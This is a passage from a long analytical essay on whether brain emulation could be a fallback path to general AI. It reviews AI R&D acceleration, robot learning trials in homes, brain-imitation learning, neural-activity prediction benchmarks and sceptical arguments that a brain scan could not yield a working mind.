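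The second estimate matters more for the fallback claim than the first, because progress could sustain itself if AI is speeding up AI research but could slow when investors lose patience if money is responsible. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which rising spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. METR also warns that Anthropic's index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

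### How engineers train a robot model

Most of the strongest robot systems now use a broadly trained learned model. One common kind, the vision-language-action model, takes camera images and an instruction in words and produces movements. Engineers usually start from a vision-language model trained on large amounts of text and images, so it can recognise a towel and interpret a request to fold it before it is trained to control a robot.

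They then add a component that generates motion. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* explains that Physical Intelligence built its model π0.7 this way, joining Google's four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to an 860-million-parameter "action expert" that produces the robot's motions. The model trains on recordings of robots at work, many of them remotely controlled by a person, and learns which movements go with which images and instructions.

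Earlier models were trained with only a short description of each task, such as "fold the t-shirt". For π0.7 the company added instructions for the individual steps, labels for the quality and speed of each demonstration, and pictures of what an intermediate step should look like. Because the labels identify clumsy attempts, the model can learn from those attempts without learning to be clumsy, and the engineers no longer have to discard failures.

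The last stage is usually fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples from one task or setting. Rivière and Denain found that the best results on hard tasks still depended on it. When Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers in October 2026, it offered them a service for uploading their own data and fine-tuning. The company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) begins its case for the service by saying that deploying robots is challenging.

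A humanoid must also stay upright. *Introducing Helix 02*, from the Californian robot maker Figure, describes a system that divides the work between layers. Figure trained the lowest layer, which handles whole-body movement, entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments at once with varied conditions. The layer above it takes in camera images, touch and the position of the body, and controls every joint down to the fingers. Training in simulation avoids the problem Tyler raises, that real robots practise slowly, at least for walking and balance. Handling objects is harder to learn this way because contact forces matter and small errors can make the robot fail, so it can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room but not when it reaches for a glass.

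### Robots in factories and unfamiliar homes

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed the best available robot for each of 14 tasks, looking at reliability, speed, cost and whether the skill transferred to new objects and places.

| Stage reached by February 2026 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; navigating underwater |
| In limited real-world use | Carrying a person through a large building; delivering food |
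| Working in the laboratory | Sorting packages; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
| Working in the laboratory with serious limits | Connecting cables inside a computer; inserting small objects; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Early research | Assembling flat-pack furniture; cooking simple meals |

Robots did well where the surroundings were controlled or forgiving. Amazon's Vulcan arm picks items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, in an area that people do not enter. Interviews with roboticists suggested that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure's humanoid robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours during a pilot at BMW's South Carolina plant, where BMW had added barriers and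 improved wireless coverage.

Rivière and Denain identified transfer as the main obstacle. They noted that most demonstrations showed a robot fine-tuned for one task in one setting, and warned readers not to assume that it could do the same task elsewhere. Two companies have since reported large tests in homes that were new to their robots.

Sunday's *ACT-2 Preview* (2026) reports that a robot succeeded in 778 of 785 attempts to fold clothes (99.1%). The company fixed the scoring rules beforehand, had a second person review each grade and collected no data in the test homes. It also tested how much the result depended on pretraining, the broad training that comes before fine-tuning. Without pretraining, the robot succeeded 96% of the time in settings where it had practised and 14% of the time elsewhere. With the full dataset, it succeeded in all 50 trials in each condition.

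This is a strong result for a narrow task. The test excluded socks and underwear, and the median fold took 2 minutes 13 seconds. Even with a 99.1% success rate, a robot would have only about a 76% chance of folding a basket of 30 garments without a failure, assuming failures are independent.

Figure tested a newer model, Helix 2.5, on a wider range of chores in September 2026 and did less well. Its robots entered 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area to tidy living rooms, make beds, and fold towels and put them away. A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), a Chinese report that describes the grading as blind. A version that wasn't pretrained on Figure's recordings of human behaviour had a 9% success rate. If trials were independent, a robot that succeeded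 56% of the time would complete three chores in a row about 18% of the time.

Both sets of figures come from the companies that built the robots. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that nobody had independently peer-reviewed Figure's results. The comparisons within each test are probably more trustworthy than the headline rates, because lenient grading or easy homes would have helped every version of the model. In both tests, broad pretraining greatly improved performance in unfamiliar places.

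It is harder to show that a robot can do a new task. π0.7 folded T-shirts with 80% success on a two-armed industrial robot, although the company had collected no folding data for that machine. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that the model cooked a sweet potato in an air fryer with 5% success without instructions and 95% with a person guiding it. The model could not carry out a long job, such as making toast, from a single command.

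Even the 95% may overstate how new the task was. The engineers found two episodes in their training data in which a robot closed an air fryer. The Decoder noticed that another dataset they used shows a robot arm opening one and putting a bottle inside. The company concedes that, with so much training data, it can hardly be sure which tasks are truly new.

Common tests would help outsiders check such claims, but Exame found no widely accepted ones in April 2026. NVIDIA publishes a leaderboard that scores robot policies on how well they recognise objects, follow spatial instructions and reason about actions. The leading entry succeeds in 81–89% of trials, depending on the category, and the runner-up in 50–56%, so the top score does not represent the whole field.

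### What the sceptics got right

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence because text teaches them too little about how the physical world behaves. Robot builders have in effect accepted part of this, since they train their models on images and recorded movement as well as words. But they also build on language models, which makes it harder to argue that such models are useless as a foundation for physical skill.

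In *HomeBody*, Gu and colleagues (2026) controlled a humanoid without a vision-language-action model. They connected OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT Astra to the robot through a small library of skills, including walking to a place, picking things up and opening drawers, and gave it a memory of what the robot had seen. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the robot gathered up coffee bags, threw away spoiled cartons and fetched medicine that was out of view. The two demonstrations are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that better general-purpose models could make robots more capable without new robot data, provided that someone has already built the basic skills.

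Reliability remains a good reason for doubt. Marcus wanted evidence at 95% or 99% success, and he still lacks it for long software tasks. In robotics, a few narrow skills have now passed his threshold. Besides Sunday's folding, Ars Technica's *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* (2026) reports a similar claim from Generalist for a range of physical skills. Nobody has shown such reliability across the range of work in an ordinary home. The $20,000 home robot NEO comes with only basic autonomy, and its maker, 1X, lets owners book a remote expert for harder jobs.

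Laundry folding shows how quickly a sceptical claim about robots can become outdated. Knowable Magazine's *Need laundry folded?* advised readers not to ask a robot, because machines still struggled with the unpredictable ways that fabric crumples. Sunday's test suggests that machines can now handle most everyday garments, though a person is still much faster.

The shortage of data is a more basic worry. Language models could learn from text already online, but no comparable store of robot movements exists. Companies have responded by recording people. Sunday trained its previous model, ACT-1, without any robot data and then had it clear tables in rented homes it had not seen. Figure's *Project Go-Big* announced a partnership with Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes, to build a large dataset of human behaviour. Figure also found that a robot trained only on video from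 a person's point of view could navigate cluttered rooms.

Recordings of people have therefore weakened the argument from scarce data but not refuted it. Video shows where a hand went but not how hard it pressed, so skills that depend on touch may need special equipment to record. In October 2026, researchers were still citing data and reliability as the obstacles to general-purpose humanoids, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report.

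Memory is another weakness. Alper Canberk of Sunday said in WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks* that many robot models perform well over short periods but cannot keep track of a job that takes them from room to room. His team trained its model on scans of more than 500 homes, then gave it a three-dimensional map to consult. The map helps the robot remember where the dishwasher is, but doesn't enable it to learn a household's habits over months.

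### Where learning could still stall

METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress at Anthropic in the following 12 months. It was not confident in this finding because it had changed its view of the possible obstacles several times during the investigation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi treats METR's report as a sign that AI may soon improve itself with little human help, though he regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Even if no obstacle appeared in that year, a forecaster could infer little from this about the following decade.

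Progress might slow on work that can't be scored automatically, because training by trial and error needs a score for each attempt. Tests can score a program, but people may disagree for years about whether a business strategy or a line of research was good. Most measures of rapid progress rely on tasks that can be scored automatically. Naam also found that the length of real tasks OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations from METR's chart had predicted. Four months is a short period, but if the pattern continued, models could keep setting benchmark records while falling well short of doing most cognitive work.

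Physical work could stall for a different reason. A robot can refold a towel that slips, but some mistakes, such as overcooking an egg, can't be undone. Rivière and Denain rank cooking among the least developed tasks because its timing makes errors permanent, kitchens vary enormously and the worst accidents are dangerous. A robot that learns mainly from its failures would have to fail many times in ways that no household would tolerate. Simulation and human video may supply the missing experience, but so far the best evidence for them comes from chores that allow a second attempt.

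Emulation would be more useful as a fallback if learned systems stalled in cognition than if they stalled only in physical work. Learned systems that could do most cognitive work could also do much of the research needed to improve robots. An emulated brain would have to use the same robots, and the best four-legged ones run for only about two hours on a battery. A stall in cognition could mean, for example, that learned systems never learned to carry a project through months of changing goals without someone to check each step. Many people do that for a living, so at least some human brains contain everything it requires.

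## The case for training AI on brain recordings instead of copying a brain

Engineers could record people's brain activity along with their behaviour and train an artificial network to match both. This may let them learn how people manage long projects without copying a brain. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern (2018), in *WBE and DRL*, calls this brain imitation learning and credits the idea to a Reddit commentator known as starspawn0. He thinks the usual debate offers a false choice between learning everything from scratch and reproducing a brain neuron by neuron. He considers whole-brain emulation in some respects the least efficient way to build general AI.

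The network would imitate what human brains have in common, so it would not need any one person's memories. That suits the fallback claim, which requires only a generic mind.

### From a recording to a training signal

In ordinary training for image recognition, a person labels a picture "cat" and software adjusts the network until it gives the same label. Brain imitation adds a record of what happened in the person's brain between seeing the picture and answering:

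1. Volunteers look at pictures, read or do tasks while instruments record their brain activity, eye movements and responses.
2. Engineers line up the recordings with what each volunteer saw and did at each moment.
3. The network takes in the same pictures or text, and sometimes the volunteer's recent brain activity, and predicts the activity and behaviour that followed.
4. Training software measures the errors in both predictions and adjusts the network's connections to reduce them.
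5. Engineers repeat the process with many people, so that the network learns what their brains share.

The software can combine the two errors into a single number:

L = L(behaviour) + λ × L(brain activity)

Engineers choose λ, which sets how much the brain recording counts. If λ is zero, the network imitates behaviour alone.

Gwern's simplest example uses eye tracking. Drivers look at the parts of a scene that matter, so a network that also learns to predict a driver's gaze does not have to work out from scratch that a pedestrian matters more than a cloud. He also suggests measuring how far apart two pictures are in meaning by comparing the brain activity they produce. Labels put a husky and a wolf in separate categories, but brain activity might also show how alike they look to a person.

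In the most ambitious version, engineers stop supplying recordings after training and instead feed the network its own predictions as its recent past, along with live input from a camera. If this worked, the network would keep behaving like a person even though nobody understood the brain it had learned from. However, small errors would accumulate because each prediction would start from the one before.

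Information theory shows why a recording could help. Let θ be the way a brain solves a task, B the behaviour and N the recorded neural activity. Mutual information, written I, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it obeys this rule:

I(θ; B, N) = I(θ; B) + I(θ; N | B)

The last term is the information the recording adds once the behaviour is known. It can't be negative, so in principle extra recordings never reduce what engineers could learn. It could be large, because a choice among 1,000 labels carries at most about 10 bits, while a recording of a few thousand neurons produces thousands of numbers several times a second. But much of the recorded activity may be noise or unrelated to the task, and a network that uses its capacity to predict it could get worse at the task.

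Gwern compares the method to distillation, in which engineers train one network to match the outputs of an already trained "teacher" network. Distillation works well partly because engineers can give the teacher unlimited examples and read out every number inside it, neither of which they can do with a person.

### Predicting activity in mice and fish

Neuroscientists have already trained large networks to predict brain activity, mostly in animals. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from the visual cortex of 73 mice. The mice watched films and images with their heads held still, but could run on a wheel. A microscope tracked calcium, which rises in a neuron when it fires, and other instruments recorded running speed and pupils. The researchers trained the network by hiding different parts of the record and having it fill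 them in.

Their main models forecast one second of activity from the previous second with a correlation of 0.25, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation rose to 0.34 when the models also received the video, and to 0.37 when they received both the video and the simultaneous activity of 256 other neurons. These scores beat earlier methods, but the highest accounts for only about 14% of the variation in activity. Even a perfect model would score below 1, since neurons respond differently each time an animal sees the same image, and the researchers did not correct for this. The model was much better at inferring the animal's gaze, pupil size and running speed from neural activity, with an average correlation of 0.77.

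Larger models did not help beyond a modest size. Increasing the model from 80 million to 300 million parameters left the forecasting score at 0.25. More data did help, but about 40 times as many recording sessions raised a small model's score only from 0.18 to 0.22. Willeke and colleagues conclude that brain models are short of data. They suggest that richer recordings might produce sudden new abilities, as larger datasets and models did for language, though they have not yet seen this in a brain model.

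More hours of recording may not be enough. *iBrain* (2026) trained a model on equal amounts of two kinds of data, the firing of individual neurons and coarser signals from electrodes inside the skull. Increasing the total from 500 to 7,160 hours raised the share of variation that the model accounted for from 88.2% to 91.4% on one test dataset and from 88.7% to 90.3% on another, and the gains shrank after 2,000 hours. The researchers suspect that long recordings of the same subject are mostly repetitive, and they recommend adding more subjects and tasks. If they are right, recording many people doing different work would be more useful than recording one expert for a year.

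Predicting a whole brain is harder still. For *ZAPBench* (2025), Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues recorded 71,721 neurons in a six-day-old zebrafish for two hours. Larval zebrafish are transparent and are the only vertebrates in which researchers can currently record nearly every neuron at once. The team held the fish's head still, showed it moving patterns and used electrical signals from its tail to work out how it was trying to swim. They then tested how well various models could forecast the next half-minute of activity.

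The models mostly beat simple baselines, but by less than the researchers had hoped future methods would. One baseline ignored the fish's recent activity and predicted each neuron's average response to the pattern on the screen. When the models had only about four seconds of past activity, 53 of 120 runs beat this baseline at the end of the half-minute. With about four minutes, the models no longer had this weakness.

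With the longer history, a model on the same benchmark that predicted each neuron's activity from its own past did about as well as models that could combine information from different neurons. This null result matters more for brain imitation because brains compute by having neurons influence one another, so a model can forecast activity fairly well and still capture little of the computation. The errors clustered in a region that probably plays a role in learning and memory. Lueckmann and colleagues caution that nobody knows how accurate the best possible forecast could be, since brain activity is partly random.

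The team has also imaged the same fish's brain with an electron microscope and is tracing its wiring. Once they finish, researchers can test whether a connectome improves the forecasts. The wiring in some fly models is already fixed by a connectome, so they are closer to emulations than any of the models above.

### Whether brain data makes AI better

Training a network to predict brain activity is useful for general AI only if it improves the network's abilities. Gwern conceded in 2018 that brain-trained systems were not necessarily the best at any task, and he suspected that engineers could usually do better by collecting more ordinary data. But he was impressed that the early experiments worked at all. He would once have laughed at the idea that EEG, which records electrical signals through the scalp, could help a computer classify music or images.

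Gwern's *‘brain imitation learning’ directory* lists later experiments with positive results. Federer and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained to mimic the brain's statistical properties became better at recognising objects. In 2025, May and colleagues reported that networks predicted motion in natural scenes better if they had first trained on spontaneous retinal activity, which occurs without visual input. Both results concern narrow visual tasks, and they suggest that some of the benefit may come from general statistical patterns. If so, engineers might be able to generate similar patterns artificially instead of recording them.

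The evidence on how much brain data might add to today's models is mixed. Aw and colleagues (2023) report that training language models to follow instructions makes them more similar to the human brain. That training uses no brain recordings, so recordings might add less to such a model than to a cruder one. In vision, Willeke and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gokce and Schrimpf that larger networks behave more like the brains they model, while the match to neural activity levels off. Supporters of brain imitation could take the levelling off as a sign that ordinary training misses something in the brain, though sceptics could reply that the networks' behaviour improved without it.

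Another limit of brain imitation is that recordings would be decisive only if a network could in principle reach general intelligence but ordinary data didn't train it to do so. For example, a model might have read thousands of finished business plans without learning how their writers decided which ideas to drop. The writers' brain activity might contain that information, but recordings would help only if instruments could pick it up. If ordinary data is enough, engineers already have enormous amounts of cheap text and video, and expensive recordings would add little. If artificial networks are the wrong kind of machine for general intelligence, training them to predict brain activity won't fix that.

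### The limits of recording living people

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of data researchers can record from neurons, based on the number of cells and the sampling speed, has grown about a hundredfold since the 2008 roadmap. But no method has yet recorded every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain, and the methods with the best coverage do not work in people.

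| Method | Typical subjects | Coverage | Finest detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG and fMRI, which tracks blood oxygen | People | Whole brain | Combined activity of large groups of neurons |
| Electrodes in the brain | Mostly animals | Hundreds to several thousand neurons | Single spikes |
| Calcium imaging | Mice | About a million neurons in the cortex | Single neurons, at low speed |
| Calcium imaging | Larval zebrafish | Nearly the whole brain | Single neurons, at low speed |

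In a human brain, 8,600 neurons would be one in ten million. Surgeons implant electrodes in people's brains mainly to treat illness, so doctors rather than AI engineers decide where most of them go. Calcium imaging at this scale relies on genetically modified animals and needs a clear view of the cells, which is possible in a zebrafish larva but blocked by the skull in humans.

The best recordings therefore come from animals that cannot do the work researchers want AI to do, such as managing projects. In the *OmniMouse* data, the mice's recorded behaviour consisted of running and eye movements. Willeke and colleagues say it is unclear whether their approach would work for more complex behaviour. People can do the work, but recordings of their brains either combine the signals of millions of cells or miss nearly all the cells.

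Better coverage would still leave gaps. Researchers can track only a few of the chemicals that adjust neural activity, such as dopamine, and many of the circuits behind hunger, pain and motivation lie deep in the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues also warn that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters. If two neurons always fire together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. A network that learns the wrong explanation can predict the recording just as well as one that learns the right one, but it will be wrong about what happens when something silences one of the neurons. Researchers can test this in animals by switching neurons on and off with light, but they can't do the same throughout a healthy person's brain. A model of a human brain left to run on its own could therefore go wrong as soon as it entered a state that the recordings had not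 covered.

### Whether emulation research would speed up AI

Gwern thinks a network trained to imitate the brain could plausibly reach general AI long before an emulation. Engineers can train the network on partial data from many people, whereas an emulation needs a complete scan and a computer large enough to run it.

The essay that calls emulation research net harmful warns about partial progress because researchers would solve the easier parts of the brain first. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron might reveal something about how brains learn. AI companies would use any partial results that were powerful, and an emulation project without such results would not have got very far. A secret project might avoid this, but the author doubts that it could keep its methods from leaking for as long as the work would take.

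The author also thinks that using machine learning to fill gaps in an emulation would make the problem worse. Usefulness is easier to measure than likeness to a human, so training tends to make a model more capable without making it much more like a person. The resulting system might match a human for 30 seconds, then diverge as it applied learning rules that no brain uses. That would be a serious defect in a system that people wanted to trust because it was human.

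The author concedes that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience, and attributes this to how little neuroscience has achieved. The argument therefore concerns neuroscience research that comes close to working, which has no track record. There is some commercial interest in such research. SiliconANGLE's *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (2026) describes a company that wants to build brain-inspired models that use much less power than language models, and puts its valuation at $2.5 billion.

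The 2026 memo on whether emulation will matter for the AI transition puts a number on the effect. Its author estimates how much sooner general AI would arrive if someone spent $100 million on emulation research:

acceleration = (neuroscience's share of AI progress) × ($100 million ÷ yearly spending on relevant neuroscience) × 1 year

The central estimates are 3% for the first term and 7% for the second, which gives about 0.8 days. The low and high cases give 0.2 and 4 days. How long general AI takes does not affect the answer, because a longer wait means more AI progress for neuroscience to contribute to, but also more neuroscience spending to dilute the $100 million.

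The 3% comes partly from a list of 20 important advances in deep learning. The author judges that neuroscience strongly influenced two of them, the original idea of a neural network and the convolutional networks used in vision, and had no real influence on 13. The author considers zero the single most likely value for neuroscience's current share, and 3% is an average that allows for surprises. The 7% assumes that the world spends $1–2 billion a year on relevant neuroscience. Elsewhere the memo gives $2–4 billion, which would roughly halve the result. The author made these estimates with help from Anthropic's Claude and calls them rough.

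A larger weakness is the assumption that a dollar spent on emulation does as much for AI as an average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. The essay's author would reject this, since a project that tries to reproduce everything the brain does has to work on its learning rules, which may be what AI companies would want. Even so, the essay and the memo disagree less than they seem to. The essay is about what would happen if an emulation project came close to success, while the memo averages over all the ways $100 million could be spent, most of which would not bring a project that far.

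Neither calculation is designed for the fallback claim, which concerns futures where learned systems have stalled. The memo allows for a stall by giving neuroscience a 20% chance per decade of supplying a missing insight that saves five years, which would raise its share of progress to 10%. After a real stall, a forecaster might triple that chance to 60%. Neuroscience's share would then be 30%, and $100 million would bring general AI forward by about eight days. This is still small, but companies that had run out of other ideas would probably spend far more than $100 million.

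### Where brain imitation belongs in the fallback calculation

Brain imitation is a variant of learning. The network gets its abilities from training on data, some of it from brains, and nothing in the method makes the network's internal causal processes match a brain's. A model like *OmniMouse* is a simulation, as Zanichelli and colleagues use the term, and running it forward would not make it an emulation.

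Counting brain imitation among the other approaches can lower the probability that emulation adds, because emulation adds probability only if every other approach fails. In the earlier made-up example, the other approaches have a 20% chance of failing and emulation has a 10% chance of succeeding if they do, so emulation adds 2 percentage points. If that 20% left out brain imitation, and brain imitation would succeed in a quarter of those cases, the chance that every other approach fails would drop to 15%. Emulation would then add 1.5 percentage points, assuming its own chance of success stayed the same.

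It might be reasonable to treat brain imitation as a small fallback within learning, for cases where networks are capable enough but learn the wrong things from ordinary data. It would not help if learned systems stalled because artificial networks were unsuitable or too expensive to train. The other main obstacle is that living human brains are hard to record. Emulation partly avoids this by scanning a dead brain, although such a scan contains no activity.

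## The case that a scan would not produce a working mind

A scan of a dead brain records its structure, and a computer would have to turn that structure back into thought. Sceptics doubt that it could, for three separate reasons. There may be no level below which a modeller can safely leave out the brain's finer detail. Human cognition may be beyond any mathematical model. Instruments may collect too little information about a human brain, however fast computers become.

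### Layers in computers and brains

The same program can run on very different machines because engineers build computers in layers. The user interface sits on top of programming languages, which sit on top of the processor's instructions, logic gates and transistors. Engineers can explain what one layer does without referring to the others, so they can replace the circuits and keep the software.

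Schulman (2009), in *Why Minds Are Not Like Computers*, argues that people who hope to copy the brain assume, without showing, that it has separable layers. Nobody designed the brain, and scientists divide its workings into psychology, biology and chemistry because that helps them explain it, but a complete account of one level has to include the levels below. He calls the mind a "tangled hierarchy" in which causes run both ways, since thinking changes the brain's structure and a chemical imbalance changes thinking. A copy would need every level that affects the mind, possibly down to elementary particles.

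Many plans for emulation treat the neuron as a black box, which a modeller can replace with anything that produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Software has black boxes because a designer can specify exactly what each one does. A neuron has no designer, so researchers can only infer its specification from observation, and Schulman asks how accurate they would have to be. A processor that executed each instruction correctly 99.9% of the time would have about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 instructions without a mistake, and less than a 0.005% chance of completing 10,000.

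Brains may tolerate errors much better than processors do. In a follow-up post for The New Atlantis, Schulman accepts that small errors might disappear as noise but thinks they might also add up to wildly different behaviour, and nobody knows which low-level details are noise. A physicist replied in the comments that neurons are too noisy for exact biological accuracy to matter. The physicist is probably right about random errors, but neural noise does not justify leaving out a process that pushes activity the same way every time, such as a hormone that makes a whole region less excitable.

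The blog essay *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2025) bases a similar objection on plasticity. Computers keep hardware and software separate, whereas brains continually rewire themselves, which is a problem for anyone hoping to extract the mind's software without the hardware. But an emulation also copies the brain's hardware, as data that the program can rewrite while it runs. Plasticity therefore adds to what researchers must know, but it doesn't make the copy impossible.

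### Where a model could stop

Sandberg and Bostrom rely on something weaker than a computer's layers. A system can have scale separation, which lets a model ignore the smallest details, without having a designer. Physicists can calculate how a hot stone cools without following its molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom's own example is a laser, whose large-scale behaviour physicists can simulate accurately without modelling individual atoms. They suggest several places where a model of the brain might stop:

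| Stopping point | What the model would leave out | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Small columns of cortex | Individual neurons | Perhaps less likely |
| Synapses | Detailed chemistry of each synapse | Possible |
| Concentrations of molecules | Movements of individual molecules | Possible |
| Atoms | Anything smaller than an atom | Likely, but demanding to compute |

Modeling the brain at the level of cortical columns looks too coarse. Sandberg and Bostrom cite a 2008 finding by Houweling and Brecht that stimulating a single neuron can influence a sensory decision, so a model without single neurons would sometimes get such decisions wrong. Modeling every atom might work in principle but not in practice. According to Schulman, the futurist Ray Kurzweil expects that needing a finer level of detail would delay the project by only a decade or two. That seems optimistic, because each finer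 level greatly increases the amount of scanning and computing required.

An experiment could settle how much detail an emulation of a small animal needs. Researchers would build a model that stops at, say, the level of synapses, and measure how far it differs from the animal when both are given new stimuli, lose particular neurons or learn something. They would then add the missing chemistry and measure again. If the first model's errors were no larger than the animal's own variation between trials, and the chemistry made no difference, a synapse-level model would be detailed enough for that animal. If every finer model behaved differently from the one before, the sceptics would have strong evidence that there is no level at which it is safe to stop adding detail.

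Zanichelli and colleagues recommend detailed work of this kind in worms, fish larvae and flies, and call the choice of essential variables "a strictly empirical question". A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because a model can have the right level of detail and still contain the wrong numbers. The length of the test also matters, because chemistry that makes no difference over a minute might determine what an animal remembers a month later. A brief match would therefore not show that an emulation could learn a job.

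### The claim that nobody can model a mind

The broadest objection applies to every kind of AI. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue, as in their earlier book, that general AI is mathematically impossible. They reason that computers run algorithms, algorithms implement mathematical models, and nobody can construct an adequate model of a system as complex as a human being in a natural and social environment.

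Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who claim that people cannot obtain the equations, parameters and starting conditions of a complex system. They do not claim that its dynamics are uncomputable once known, so their argument differs from Penrose's view that an ordinary computer could not reproduce what the brain does.

Their formal argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a process that is not ergodic, a gamble in which each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability:

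average growth per round across all players = ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

typical growth per round for one player = √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.95

After 100 rounds, the average wealth of an enormous crowd of players would have grown about 130-fold, but a typical player would have about half a percent of the original stake. The average would therefore be a very poor estimate of almost every player's wealth.

Landgrebe and Smith see a related weakness in machine learning. Good results in training guarantee good results later only if the later cases come from the same distribution, and Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never has a fixed distribution. This argument applies to learned systems, but an emulation copies the mechanism that produces behaviour and does not have to infer it from a sample, so they need other arguments against emulation.

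One objection is that an exact simulation would need the quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, as well as the state of the brain's surroundings, and nobody can measure all that. This matters only if a model has to represent individual particles, because a model at the level of synapses or chemical concentrations would need far less data.

They also argue that a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only "one trajectory" and could not predict an open environment. But each person's life is also one trajectory, and people do their jobs without being able to predict the whole world. An emulation that received new inputs would respond to them much as its donor might have.

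Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replied that the book shows only that modelling a brain is very difficult. Mathematicians may have no suitable method today, but the book's thesis requires that no such method could ever exist. There is a proof of this kind for the halting problem. A program that could always tell whether any other program would eventually stop would lead to a contradiction, so it cannot exist. The book cites this result but offers no comparable proof about brains. It says only that people cannot model the nervous system with "any existing form of mathematics". It also appeals to the physicists Feynman and Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever be developed, but Rapaport does not accept their authority as proof.

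He also denies that general AI needs a perfect model. People drive and hold conversations with very incomplete knowledge, and an AI would only have to fall within the range of human ability.

The book does argue for distrusting imperfect models because their results deviate exponentially from reality. Weather models have this problem, and *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares the best possible machine copy of a mind to a weather forecast. But a weather model that no longer matches the real atmosphere can still produce realistic weather. Similarly, an emulation could diverge from its donor's exact thoughts and still think like a person, which is all the fallback needs.

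Part of Rapaport's reply does not help the case for emulation. He thinks AI researchers do not need to copy the brain because they can aim directly at its abilities, but the fallback claim concerns cases where they have tried that and failed.

The book also claimed that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation, yet language models now converse fluently on a huge range of subjects. Landgrebe and Smith answer that benchmarks exaggerate what these models can do, partly because test questions leak into the training data. They cite an OpenAI audit that found material flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems from a coding benchmark. Leaked answers do inflate scores, but some of the flawed tests rejected correct programs, which would have lowered scores.

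If Landgrebe and Smith are right, learned systems and emulation both fail. Suppose that, in the earlier made-up example, their objection explained a quarter of the other approaches' failures, and emulation had a 10% chance of working only in the rest. Emulation would then have a 7.5% chance across all the cases where the others failed, and would add 1.5 percentage points to the overall chance of success instead of 2.

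### How much of a brain anyone can measure

Even if brains have a safe stopping point and the mathematics is available, researchers must still find out what to put in the model. Ruohan Zhang and colleagues address this problem in a 2026 review, *Building digital twin brains at the limits of measurement*. A University of Warwick press release about the review, *How close are we to building a digital copy of the human brain?*, describes its "measurement-defined emulation scale". On this scale, a model's possible fidelity depends more on the resolution and completeness of the measurements, and on whether researchers can update them, than on the number of neurons in the model.

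More computing power cannot make up for missing measurements. If a scan left one unknown number at each of 10¹⁴ synapses, a faster computer could try more guesses, but there would be no way to identify the right one without some other record of the brain, such as a recording of its activity. Zanichelli and colleagues report that datasets combining structure and activity from the same individual are exceptionally rare, and that the few available often lack the molecular labels needed to constrain a model.

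Current models of individual people's brains show how little coarse measurements reveal. Researchers report in MedBound Times that most of these models, called "brain twins," perform barely better than they would with a random stranger's wiring diagram. This is a serious failing in a model meant to guide one patient's treatment, but it matters less for the fallback, which needs a working brain, though not a particular person's. Still, a model that works almost as well with a stranger's wiring may be making little use of the wiring.

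By the University of Warwick's definition, a digital twin represents a particular living person and also has to keep changing as that person learns, ages or falls ill. Researchers therefore have to measure the same living brain repeatedly. They propose combining electron microscopy of small regions with statistical maps of cells and circuits and an MRI scan of the whole brain. An emulated worker can diverge from its donor as soon as it starts running, so its builders need to capture the donor's brain only once. They can use a destructive scan, which shows far more detail than MRI.

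But modellers can also use a living brain to correct their model. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a 2025 simulator that took in recordings from macaques' brains in real time and updated its internal states. Once a donor has died, modellers can compare an emulation only with records from the donor's life and with what they know about other brains. Researchers can also update a digital twin with changes they measure after the living subject has learned something. An emulation has to learn on its own, by rules that the scan may not reveal.

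Builders who want only a generic brain have more freedom to fill gaps in the scan. If a scan did not show which receptors a synapse had, they could use typical values for that type of cell, measured in other people or animals. Nobody knows how much of the missing detail they could fill in this way. Values that are each typical might not work together, and a brain without its fine adjustments might lose the skills that made it worth copying.

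Better instruments could reduce the shortage of measurements, which has little to do with most of the reasons learned systems might stall. The University of Warwick considers a synapse-level map of a human brain far beyond what is now technically and economically feasible, but this judgement covers only current methods.

### Competence without consciousness

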